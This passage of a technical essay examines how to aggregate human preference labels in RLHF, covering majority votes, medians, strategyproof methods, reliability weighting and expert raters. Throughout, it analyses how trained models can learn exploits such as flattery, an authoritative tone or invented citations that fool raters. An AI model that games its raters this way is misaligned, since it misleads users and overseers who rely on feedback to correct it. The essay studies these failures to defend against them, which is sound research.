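Neutral raters may also make the same guesses. If they all pick the reply on the left, and the developer randomises the order, the neutral members of a five-person panel all vote the same way on each item. The exploit then wins only 50.4 per cent of items, because it wins only when the neutral raters pick it or at least three raters are fooled. The 59 per cent figure therefore applies to raters whose guesses are completely independent. Measuring how close real raters come to that would require repeated judgements of matched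 pairs.

### What training can climb

Reinforcement learning works in small steps, and a mean label rewards each step towards fooling more raters. An exploit that fools 2 per cent of raters gets a little extra reward and a variant that fools 3 per cent gets a little more, so training can strengthen the exploit from the start.

A strict majority removes most of the early slope, provided neutral raters don't guess. When an exploit fools a share $s$ of raters and needs three votes out of five, its chance of winning rises with $s$ at the rate

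$$30\,s^2(1-s)^2$$

When votes are averaged, an exploit's reward rises at a constant rate of 1 as the share of susceptible raters grows. Under a majority vote, the rate is only 0.003 when 1 per cent of raters are susceptible, and the exploit wins about one item in 100,000. The rate is 0.24 at 10 per cent, passes 1 at about 24 per cent, and peaks at 1.9 when half the raters are susceptible. If every rater voted on every item, the reward would be flat below one half and would jump at that point. A model that began with a weak exploit would get almost no signal that a stronger version was worth trying.

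Strict majority labels keep training from building up an exploit gradually, but a model can still arrive at one in other ways. Suppose that seven different exploits each fool 10 per cent of raters independently. A reply that combines all seven fools about 52 per cent. With mean labels, training could add the exploits one at a time, because each earns a reward. With strict majority labels, the first few earn almost nothing, so the model would have to produce most of the combination by chance or have learned it before this stage of training.

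The language model also trains against a reward model rather than the panel itself. A reward model that fits a smooth curve to the labels may turn the sharp threshold back into a gentle slope. The formula therefore gives only the ideal case, and how flat the reward is below one half has to be measured on the reward model.

### When an exploit fools most raters

Majority voting strengthens an exploit that fools more than half of raters. If a tactic fools 60 per cent of raters and harms the other 40 per cent, who notice and vote against it, a vote of all raters records a clear win for the tactic. The label does not show that 40 per cent objected. Smaller panels vary more, but panels of five would still favour the tactic on 68 per cent of items, and panels of 25 on 85 per cent.

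Scores can reveal the harm, and in this case the mean reveals it better than the median. Suppose everyone gives the plain reply a 4 out of 5. With the tactic added, the 60% of raters who are fooled give it a 5 and the 40% who are harmed give it a 1. The mean falls from 4 to 3.4, but the median rises from 4 to 5. A few enthusiastic scores have little effect on the median, and for the same reason it can fail to reflect very low scores from a large minority.

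Votes can do great harm when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves this for random dictatorship, a rule that decides as a randomly chosen person would. Like majority voting, this rule uses the direction of people's preferences and ignores their strength. When a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, the rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible welfare.

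Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how far this occurs in practice by fitting preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The worst case did not generally arise, and random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. But under random dictatorship, some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot replies fared worse than if the model had chosen at random. The same was true under ordinary RLHF and under a rule that maximised average welfare.

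The losses look modest, but Wojtowicz and colleagues infer each person's welfare from that person's own choices, so a rater who prefers a misleading reply counts as better off with it. Their data therefore can't show how much people lose when an exploit has shaped their preferences, only how much they lose when they are outvoted.

### Taking the median across raters

A majority vote on each item combines raters' guesses before the guesses average out. Developers who know which rater gave each label can instead first estimate each rater's preferences from many comparisons and then take the median across raters.

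Suppose each rater judges 400 pairs that differ only in the exploit. A neutral rater will choose the exploit about half the time, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If 10 per cent of raters are susceptible, the median rater chooses the exploit about 50.4 per cent of the time, while the mean is 55 per cent. With only 25 pairs per rater, the median is about 51.4 per cent. With one pair per rater, each rater's estimate is a single vote, so the median is an ordinary majority vote and has the same problems.

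In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) develop a method of this kind to guard against raters who lie. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. The researchers show that one strategic rater can ruin an existing method that aims to maximise raters' average welfare. In their worst case, a rater who disagrees strongly with all the others greatly exaggerates a preference about a feature that affects nobody's welfare. This shifts the model so far that average welfare falls almost to zero.

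The proposed alternative, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, treats a reward as a weighted sum of known features of a response. For each rater, it finds the weights that make that rater's choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE) and draws a region of plausible weights around them. For every combination of plausible weights, it takes the median of each weight across raters. It then scores each candidate model by the least favourable of these medians and picks the model with the highest score. A rater whose weight is already above the median can't move the median by exaggerating that weight.

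The guarantee is approximate. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, rater $i$ can gain no more from misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number of raters, and $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large when rater $i$'s comparisons contain little information about some of the behaviours a model could adopt. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many comparisons from each rater.

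Full strategyproofness would reduce average welfare far more. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, where $k$ is the number of raters. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies here that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can give low average welfare, because the other raters may want the opposite of what the fixed rater wants, and the two options may be worthless to everybody.

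The median method avoids this result by settling for an approximate guarantee and by assuming that a model can vary each feature independently of the others. It still gives up some welfare, by an amount of at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. The part on the left comes from using a median in place of a mean, and it shrinks as raters are added. The part on the right comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of raters unless each of them also makes more comparisons.

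Fooled raters who vote for flattery because they like it are reporting a real preference, so a guarantee against misreporting doesn't protect against the exploit. Using the median may still help. If 10 per cent of raters give flattery a weight of 2 and the rest give it 0, the mean weight is 0.2 and the median is 0, so flattery earns no reward under the median. This requires flattery to have its own feature. If one feature covers both flattery and ordinary politeness, which most raters like, its median weight will be positive and both will be rewarded.

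The paper's measure of welfare takes every rater's preferences at face value, so ignoring those fooled raters counts as a loss. The welfare guarantee also relies on the median getting close to the mean as the number of raters grows. But with weights of 0 and 2 in those proportions, the two stay 0.2 apart however many raters there are. That gap protects against the exploit, but it also harms a minority with a real need.

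The method also needs many labels from each person. If InstructGPT's contractors shared the work evenly, each ranked responses to roughly 800 prompts, which might be enough to estimate their individual preferences over a small number of features. Chatbot users rate so few replies that their individual preferences would be very hard to estimate.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a simpler way to achieve strategyproofness when preferences are linear in known features and the developer already knows which option each person prefers. The developer can settle each query by any vote in which more support for an option never reduces its chances. Majority rule qualifies, and raters can't exaggerate under it because a vote records only which option they prefer, not how strongly. Ordinary RLHF on pooled votes comes close to such a rule when each rater's choices are nearly deterministic and the training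 queries resemble those in deployment. A developer who removes the incentive to lie can still reward flattery, because the honest votes of raters fooled by it count like any others.

### What reward models learn from majority labels

A majority verdict is only a training target that the reward model must still learn from. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared reward models trained on majority labels with others trained on every rater's label. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and tested the reward models on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

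Training on majority labels made the reward models favour one reply more strongly, even when most raters had called the pair a tie. On such pairs in MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the reply it scored higher a 66 per cent chance of winning on average, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained on all labels. These figures can't fall below 50 per cent because they always refer to the higher-scoring reply. They correspond to reward gaps of about 0.66 and 0.32. On HelpSteer2 the figures were closer, at 67 and 63 per cent.

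These ties are the closest thing in the data to an exploit that leaves most raters neutral. They suggest that majority labels can enlarge any small preference a reward model has learned. The researchers didn't check which features decided the ties, so the data don't show that majority labels favoured exploits.

HelpSteer2's raters had also scored each reply from 1 to 5, so the researchers could train reward models to predict scores directly. Models trained on majority labels predicted scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points between the two replies in a pair when raters agreed, and still by 1.22 points when they disagreed. The difference was 1.34 points on the most divided pairs, where some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

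Training on every label reduced the reward gaps but didn't help the reward models separate divided pairs from agreed ones. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels. Two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.494 and 0.400, so greater size alone didn't solve the problem.

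Replacing the raters with a language model wouldn't restore the missing ties either. In the same study, a language model judge picked a winner on 43 per cent of the MultiPref pairs that most raters had called ties, and on 52 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. It picked a winner on 74 per cent of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73 per cent of its agreed ones.

A reward model that predicted a spread as well as an average did help. It treated each reply's reward as a bell curve and learned from all the raters' labels, including whether a preference was slight or strong. It predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard models did. Its AUROCs of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 were an improvement, but it would still miss many divided pairs.

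Wojtowicz and colleagues' theory helps explain why keeping every label may not be enough. They show that a model fitted to pooled votes matches the raters' vote shares on average across queries, weighted by the features of the replies, but not necessarily on each query. A reward model can therefore overstate the preference on one divided pair, understate it on another, and still fit the pooled data as well as its features allow.

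## Weighting raters by expertise or measured reliability

Averages and majority votes count every rater equally, even when some are far more accurate than others. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of how well groups read spinal scans, describes earlier experiments on visual perception in which groups did better than their best member when members were about equally accurate, but worse when their accuracy differed widely. Research on breast and skin cancer diagnosis found something similar. Reliability weights reduce this loss of accuracy by giving the better raters more say, but they protect against exploits only if those raters are also harder to fool.

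### The log-odds weight

Suppose that one of two replies really is better and that each is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. Rater $i$ picks the better reply with a known probability $p_i$, independently of the other raters. By Bayes' rule, the odds that reply $a$ is the better one are

$$\prod_{i \text{ votes } a} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\times \prod_{i \text{ votes } b} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

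Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote for $a$ adds and each vote for $b$ subtracts the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The developer should choose $a$ when the total is positive. Under these assumptions, no other rule is right more often.

An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. If the expert prefers $a$ and four of the weaker raters prefer $b$, $a$ wins by 2.20 to 1.62 and has a 64 per cent chance of being the better reply. Outvoting the expert would take six of the weaker raters. With these five raters, a simple majority is right 79 per cent of the time, while the weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time because it always follows the expert.

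A rater who guesses is right 50 per cent of the time and has a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other reply. This would be ideal if the weights reflected accuracy on pairs where the worse reply contains an exploit. Neutral raters, who guess on these pairs, would then have no influence, and susceptible raters' votes for the exploit would count against the reply that contains it.

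But a rater normally gets a single weight for all pairs. Take a rater who is right on 90 per cent of ordinary pairs but always wrong on the 5 per cent of pairs in which the worse reply uses an exploit. Their overall accuracy is 85.5 per cent and their weight is 1.77, which is still enough to outvote four raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

### Credentials, test questions and agreement

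Nobody knows raters' true accuracies, so developers have to estimate them. Credentials are the simplest guide, but they don't always predict better labels. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) compared experts with CrowdTruth, a method that combines crowdworkers' labels using measures of their quality. CrowdTruth did as well as experts at finding medical relations in text and events in news, and much better at interpreting sounds. These comparisons used reference labels that the researchers assembled themselves, and CrowdTruth scored lower when the experts' labels served as the reference.

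Developers can also give raters test questions with known answers, but a short test measures accuracy imprecisely. A rater with a true accuracy of 90 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of getting ten out of ten, which would give them an infinite weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. A perfect score then gives a weight of 2.40 and a score of eight gives 1.10, although the same person could easily get either score. Longer tests are still imprecise. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, people's scores on half of a 30-question quiz correctly predicted which of two people would do better on the other half 79 per cent of the time.

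When there are no known answers, developers can measure how often raters agree with each other. If two raters with accuracies $p$ and $q$ make independent errors, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A more accurate rater agrees with other raters more often when they are right more than half the time, and less often when they are usually wrong.

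Asking raters how confident they are doesn't avoid this problem. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired up people who had worked alone and, on each trial, took the answer of whichever was more confident. The answers chosen this way beat the better individual's on a perceptual task, but did worse when most participants were wrong. Koriat suggests this happens because confidence follows how widely people share a judgement, not how accurate it is.

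### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' errors and the true labels together. For pairs of replies, a simplified version works as follows:

1. Guess the better reply in each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of pairs on which they match the guess.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the probability that each reply is the better one.
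4. Re-estimate the accuracies, counting each possible label in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 45 pairs, Ana is outvoted on 13, and Ben and Carla are each outvoted on 21. The table covers the 13 pairs on which Ana is outvoted.

| Stage | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Carla's | Chance that Ana is right when outvoted |
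|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| After one update | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| After six updates | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Settled | 90% | 70% | 62% |

At first the majority labels make Ben and Carla look more accurate than they are, because each of them helps decide the labels used to measure their accuracy. But each agrees with Ana more often than with the other, as one would expect if Ana were the most accurate. The accuracy estimates gradually shift until Ana's vote outweighs the other two combined.

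If every label were reversed and the three raters had accuracies of 10, 30 and 30 per cent, the model would fit the votes equally well, so the votes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Starting from majority labels leads to the explanation in which most raters are usually right. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it fails on pairs where an exploit fools most raters.

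The full method replaces each rater's accuracy with a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to votes for one reply, the other reply, or a tie. The matrix records how often a rater gives each verdict for each correct answer, so the estimates can allow for someone who calls a tie whenever the choice is hard. It has no separate error rates for pairs that contain flattery.

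### Weighted votes in simulated crowds

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested reliability weights on simulated robots before language-model researchers adopted the technique. Its spectral method measures how closely each pair of users' votes move together, then uses the entries of the leading eigenvector of the resulting covariance matrix as weights. Users whose votes closely follow the main shared pattern get large weights.

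The researchers simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, 100 of each size, judging clips of a walking robot. Most users had error rates between 15 and 40 per cent. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than majority voting in about 90 per cent of crowds, though usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when users differed more in accuracy. Robots trained on the weighted labels performed better on all three tasks in a crowd where weighting reduced the error rate by about four points, but weighting made little difference in a crowd where the two methods had similar error rates.

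Another of their experiments is more relevant to exploits. Of 15 simulated users, 11 wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the two groups had clearly separate weights, divided at about zero. Later the robot had learned to do both, so the groups no longer disagreed about which clip was better, and their weights no longer differed. Likewise, weights can't distinguish susceptible raters from other raters unless the data contain pairs on which the exploit changes the susceptible raters' votes.

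The simulation also favours the method, because Chhan and colleagues assume that most users judge by the true reward and that every user labels every pair. In real preference data, each rater usually labels only a small share of the pairs.

### Weighted votes in language-model training

Huang and colleagues ran Dawid and Skene's procedure on real votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to infer which reply in each pair was better, and discarded pairs for which the most probable answer was a tie. They then weighted each remaining pair by how strongly its raters agreed, with more reliable raters counting for more. A pair with evenly divided votes got a weight of 0.50, and a pair with unanimous votes got 0.88.

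To test the method, the researchers trained two small language models with DPO and two related techniques, using either the new labels or labels that counted every rater equally. Two automated benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, compared the trained models' answers with those of older versions of GPT-4. The new labels raised the AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for answer length, in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and technique. They raised the Arena-Hard win rate in 10 and lowered it slightly in two.

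The next table separates the parts of the method for one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref.

| Labels used in training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater counts equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
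| Inferred preferences and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from inferring the preferences. Some may come from removing doubtful pairs, because the procedure classed 29 per cent of MultiPref pairs as ties, against 12 per cent under equal votes. Removing the pairs on which raters said they were least confident produced over half of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard, but much less of its gain on AlpacaEval.

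The reliability estimates also have weaknesses. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to raters who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used a label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater who gave it.

These results show that weighting can improve a model's scores on general benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues didn't test for exploits. Their method could even help an exploit, because the agreement weight ignores tie votes. If two raters choose the flattering reply and two mark a tie, the pair counts as unanimous and would get the highest weight, unless the earlier step had classed it as a tie and removed it.

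### Weights without repeated labels

Most comparisons in standard training data have one label, which leaves no disagreement to learn from. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore attach a weight to each comparison instead of each rater. Let $p$ be the probability, according to the model in training, that the reply the rater chose is the better one. The researchers model the chance of seeing the rater's label as

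$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

The method uses a label as given when its weight is 1, ignores it when the weight is one half, and reverses it when the weight is 0. Training begins with ordinary DPO, in which all weights are 1. The method then lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts, trains the model again with the new weights, and repeats these steps. This resembles Dawid and Skene's loop, with the model in place of the other raters.

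Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what one label can show. Even if the true rewards are known, and a label is as likely to be reversed as correct, the best possible test for a reversed label is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in reward between the two replies. With a difference of 3.5 the test is wrong 3 per cent of the time, but with a difference of 0.2 it is wrong 45 per cent of the time, which is barely better than guessing. A label that puts flattery ahead of a far better reply may therefore stand out. A label that settles a close contest in favour of flattery will not.

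For their main experiment, the researchers took 19,852 comparisons from a public dataset, reversed up to 30 per cent of the labels at random, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A separate reward model judged its answers against those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, ordinary DPO won 45.9 per cent of the time, and with 30 per cent reversed it won 34.5 per cent. The weighted method won 53.4 and 55.1 per cent, although it found only about 30 per cent of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged 11 to 13 per cent of the others. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well on average.

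Random reversals are an easier problem than exploits because they don't push the model in any consistent direction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that when reversals depend on a feature of the replies, even a minority of them can spoil the initial DPO fit. In their simulation of this case, the estimate of what raters prefer had an angular error of 0.591 with ordinary DPO, 0.566 with the weighted method, and 0.153 with a fit to the correct labels. The weights closed only about 6 per cent of the gap between ordinary DPO and the fit to the correct labels.

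Flattery is a feature of this kind. Once the initial model has learned to favour it, the labels of raters who preferred the plain reply contradict the model. If the learned preference is strong enough, the method will give less weight to those labels, even though they could have corrected the preference.

### Accurate raters who are still susceptible

With weighted votes, an exploit wins more than half of the vote when susceptible raters hold more of the total weight than objecting ones. The break-even point therefore depends on each group's weight instead of its number of raters.

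In the opening example, one of the ten raters falls for flattery. If that rater has a measured accuracy of 60 per cent and the other nine have 90 per cent, the susceptible rater holds 2 per cent of the weight, and flattery's expected share of the vote falls from 55 to 51 per cent. If the accuracies are swapped, the susceptible rater holds 38 per cent of the weight, and flattery's expected share rises to 69 per cent. Weighting by general accuracy helps only if accurate raters are less susceptible.

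In one well-documented case, raters were fooled despite good test results. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowdworkers with perfect approval records on earlier tasks. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes swapped in a reply to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated it below the genuine reply over 97 per cent of the time.

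In a follow-up with a similar procedure, the researchers secretly instructed language models to sound either cautious or authoritative. They asked one group of crowdworkers to look for errors in the replies and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the replies.

| How the model was told to sound | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
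|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the authoritative replies, where the crowdworkers counted the fewest. A confident tone is therefore an effective exploit, and a test based on mismatched replies wouldn't identify the raters who fall for it. The researchers caution that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The figures also don't show whether every crowdworker missed the errors. In the first experiment, the researchers combined the crowdworkers' error labels by taking the most common answer. If they did so again, a few crowdworkers may have noticed the errors but been outvoted.

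Large differences in weight also remove the protection of a panel. In the earlier panel of five, where neutral raters could abstain and three votes were required, an exploit that fooled 10 per cent of raters won only 0.9 per cent of items. If one member instead has the expert's weight of 2.20, the other four have 0.41 each, and approval requires more than half of the total weight, the expert alone can approve an item and the other four together cannot. The exploit then wins whenever it fools the expert, which is 10 per cent of the time. The weighted panel would match the equal one only if the exploit had a less than 1 per cent chance of fooling the expert.

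A developer could cap the weights so that no single rater can decide an item. This restores some protection against a fooled expert but loses some of the accuracy that justified unequal weights.

### When fooled raters agree with each other

Agreement-based weights can favour raters who fall for an exploit, because those raters agree with each other. For example, suppose five raters are each right on 80 per cent of ordinary pairs. One pair in five contains an exploit that makes the reply worse, and on these pairs three raters always choose the exploit while the other two always choose the better reply. Even if the method finds the right answer on every ordinary pair, it will take the majority's wrong answer on the rest. It will therefore estimate accuracy at 84 per cent for each fooled rater and 64 per cent for each of the other two, when the true figures are the reverse. The fooled raters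 each get a weight of 1.66, and the other two each get 0.58.

A fooled minority can also gain weight if the other raters are guessing. If all the pairs differ only in the exploit, only the susceptible raters' votes are correlated, so the spectral method would give those raters all the weight. Ordinary pairs dilute this effect. Suppose 10 raters in 100 are susceptible, a fifth of the pairs differ only in the exploit, and everyone is right on 80 per cent of the other pairs. Each susceptible rater then gets only about 7 per cent more weight than a neutral one, but should get less.

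In Chhan and colleagues' hopping robot example, the dividing line was at about zero, so users in the minority had mostly negative weights and the weighted vote counted their preferences backwards. If those users had been the few raters who noticed an exploit, their objections would have counted in its favour.

### Whether experts resist better

The case for giving experts more weight is strongest when the exploit imitates expertise. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a poor explanation seem better. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, people rated how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations gave a real reason and others only restated the finding, and each kind appeared with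 and without superfluous neuroscience.

People without training could tell good explanations from bad ones until researchers added neuroscience, which made the bad ones much more believable. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *If it sounds like neuroscience it must be true*, only people with advanced training in cognitive science were unaffected. Experts may even rate an explanation lower because of such an addition. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a later study by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins in which experts thought irrelevant neuroscience made good explanations worse, while non-experts gave higher ratings to explanations that included it.

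The Psychologist objects that the extra text in the 2008 experiment may have worked because it hid the circular reasoning, not because it was about the brain. This matters little to a developer, since padding that hides a flaw is also an exploit. A more serious limitation is that these experts were judging claims in their own field, so the result doesn't show that a neuroscientist would resist flattery or a confident answer about tax law.

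Experts also don't always check what they could. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) observed ten domain experts as they tested a system that answers questions about research papers. When the system gave full citations, only one expert set out to check them. Others found wrong citations by accident. An invented reference could therefore fool people who know enough to expose it. Ten people are too few to reliably estimate how often experts check citations, and the study had no crowdworkers for comparison.

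Few studies directly compare expert and non-expert raters on the outputs of language models. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were looking for. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which studies people who label text while seeing a language model's suggestions, notes that crowdworkers may be particularly susceptible to such influence but leaves open whether domain experts would rely on the suggestions less. OpenAI's expert testers sensed something wrong with the GPT-4o update that trial users liked, but that is only one case. The evidence supports giving experts more weight on questions in their field, at least when they have time to check the answers, but little of it bears on exploits that work through raters' vanity or mood.

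Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. But he adds that experts to judge long answers are notoriously hard to find, and that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. An expert's accuracy on an earlier model's replies may therefore overstate their accuracy on the next model's.

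### Tests that contain the exploit

Supporters of weighting can reply that these are faults of the tests, and that developers should include known exploits in them. A developer could write pairs in which the worse reply flatters the user, sounds more certain or cites a paper that doesn't exist. A few pairs are enough to spot a fully susceptible rater. Given five pairs, such a rater would choose the exploit every time, which someone guessing has only a 3 per cent chance of doing.

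The developer should score these pairs separately. If they make up 5 per cent of a general test, a rater who fails all of them can still keep a high weight. In the earlier example, the weight fell only from 2.20 to 1.77. Separate scores also let the developer weight raters differently for each exploit. A rater who enjoys flattery but always checks citations would then lose influence only over flattering replies. Applying these weights requires a way to detect the exploit in new replies, and a developer with a good detector could instead subtract the exploit's advantage from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues propose.

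These tests cover only the exploits that someone thought to include. Training still rewards any other exploit that works on the raters who passed, and those raters now have more weight. The developer would have to keep adding test pairs based on what the latest model does, and the people writing them would have to be able to recognise new exploits.

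## The case for averaging every rater's judgement

All the alternatives to averaging reduce some raters' influence, and a developer who can't yet recognise an exploit may discount the wrong people. With averaging, the developer doesn't have to choose whom to discount. Its defenders can also argue that it produces better reward models, because the labels that other methods discard contain information.

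### What a majority label leaves out

A vote of 3 to 2 and a vote of 5 to 0 produce the same majority label, although only the first shows that raters found the choice hard. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) worked out the drawbacks of discarding this information. They compared a model fitted to every rater's label, which amounts to fitting the mean label, with the same model fitted to majority labels.

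In their theory, an item has features $x$, and a rater gives it a positive label with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$. If $x$ is the difference in features between two replies, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear reward. Raters can differ in how carefully they judge, but they all share the weights $\theta$, so they value the same things. The direction of $\theta$ determines which reply the model ranks higher. With $n$ items, many labels $m$ on each, and features that follow a bell curve, the variance of the estimated direction is roughly

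$$\frac{c_1}{nm} \;\text{ with every label} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c_2}{n\sqrt{m}} \;\text{ with majority labels}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Four times as many raters per item cut the variance to a quarter if the developer keeps every label, but only to a half if the developer keeps the majority verdicts. This is because a majority verdict tells the model little unless the vote could have gone either way. In a large panel that happens only when raters are almost evenly divided, which is true of about one item in $\sqrt{m}$.

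Majority labels also exaggerate the rewards, by a factor that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. In the flattery example, the exploit's reward gap is 0.20 with single votes, 0.38 with majority verdicts from five raters who flip coins when indifferent, and about 0.8 with verdicts from 25. Cheng and colleagues prove that a developer can't recover the right scale from majority labels without also knowing how many raters voted and how their errors arise.

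### When majority labels are safer

The advantage of keeping every label depends on having the right formula for raters' errors. Suppose some raters occasionally press the wrong button, so that even obvious comparisons aren't unanimous. The variance with every label is then proportional to

$$\frac{e + v/m}{n}$$

where $e$ comes from using the wrong formula and $v$ from chance. Adding raters to each item reduces only the second part. Majority labels keep improving at their slower rate, because they depend mainly on which side raters lean towards. Cheng and colleagues therefore see practical value in cleaning labels when nobody can model the errors correctly. If the developer can accurately estimate each rater's reliability, though, including those estimates in the fit restores the faster rate without discarding any labels.

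Item difficulty also matters. Majority labels lose little when most items are close to 50/50. When most items are easy, majority labels become almost perfectly predictable, which can make the fit unstable.

The researchers tested the theory on images. One dataset had 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels. Models fitted to every label predicted raters' choices better than models fitted to majority labels, and their probabilities were closer to the actual vote shares. Another dataset had 10,000 images, each with about 50 labels. Raters were unanimous on more than 80 per cent of these, and the two methods barely differed. When the researchers kept only the 441 images on which at most 90 per cent of raters agreed, using every label was again better.

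These experiments measured error against the raters' own labels, so they show that raw labels help a model predict raters. A reward model that predicts raters more accurately will also predict the fooled ones more accurately. The theory has the same limitation because it assumes that raters share the same weights, while a susceptible rater gives weight to flattery that others don't. Using every label would then estimate the 55 per cent preference for flattery more precisely, but wouldn't correct it.

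### Matching the raters or matching the truth

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often something happens. Cheng and colleagues measure how often raters choose a label, whereas Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, measure how often the chosen answer is correct. Vote shares typically underestimate the latter, so an answer chosen by 70 per cent of raters is typically right more than 70 per cent of the time.

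Suppose that each rater in a very large crowd is independently right 70 per cent of the time. The vote will always split about 70 to 30 in favour of the correct answer. The majority is practically certain to be right, but the vote share, read as a probability, still implies a 30 per cent chance of error. Singer and colleagues prove that in large crowds a vote share can be calibrated only if raters are, on average, almost always right.

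Dawid and Skene's method has the opposite fault and is too confident. Across 39 datasets of human labels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for vote shares and 13.6 for Dawid and Skene's method. A standard correction, which needs some items with known answers, reduced the gap to 5.9 points for Dawid and Skene's method but only to 10.6 for vote shares. These results are evidence against relying on the plain average for factual questions with an answer key.

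The caution of averaging is more useful when many raters have been fooled. Suppose 14 of 25 raters choose a flattering reply, and a method that assumes independent errors puts each rater's accuracy at 80 per cent. That method would give the flattering reply a 98 per cent probability of being better. Averaging the votes would give a label of 56 per cent, which is still too high if the replies are equally good but would do much less damage in training.

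### One label for each comparison

A limited budget is another argument for collecting only one label per comparison. A developer who can afford 50,000 labels can have 50,000 comparisons judged once or 10,000 judged five times. Cheng and colleagues' formulas favour the first option. With $N$ labels in total, $n = N/m$, and the variances become proportional to the following:

| How the developer uses the labels | Variance for $N$ labels in total |
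|---|---|
| Every label, right formula for errors | $c_1/N$ |
| Every label, wrong formula for errors | $(me + v)/N$ |
| Majority labels, large panels | $c_2\sqrt{m}/N$ |

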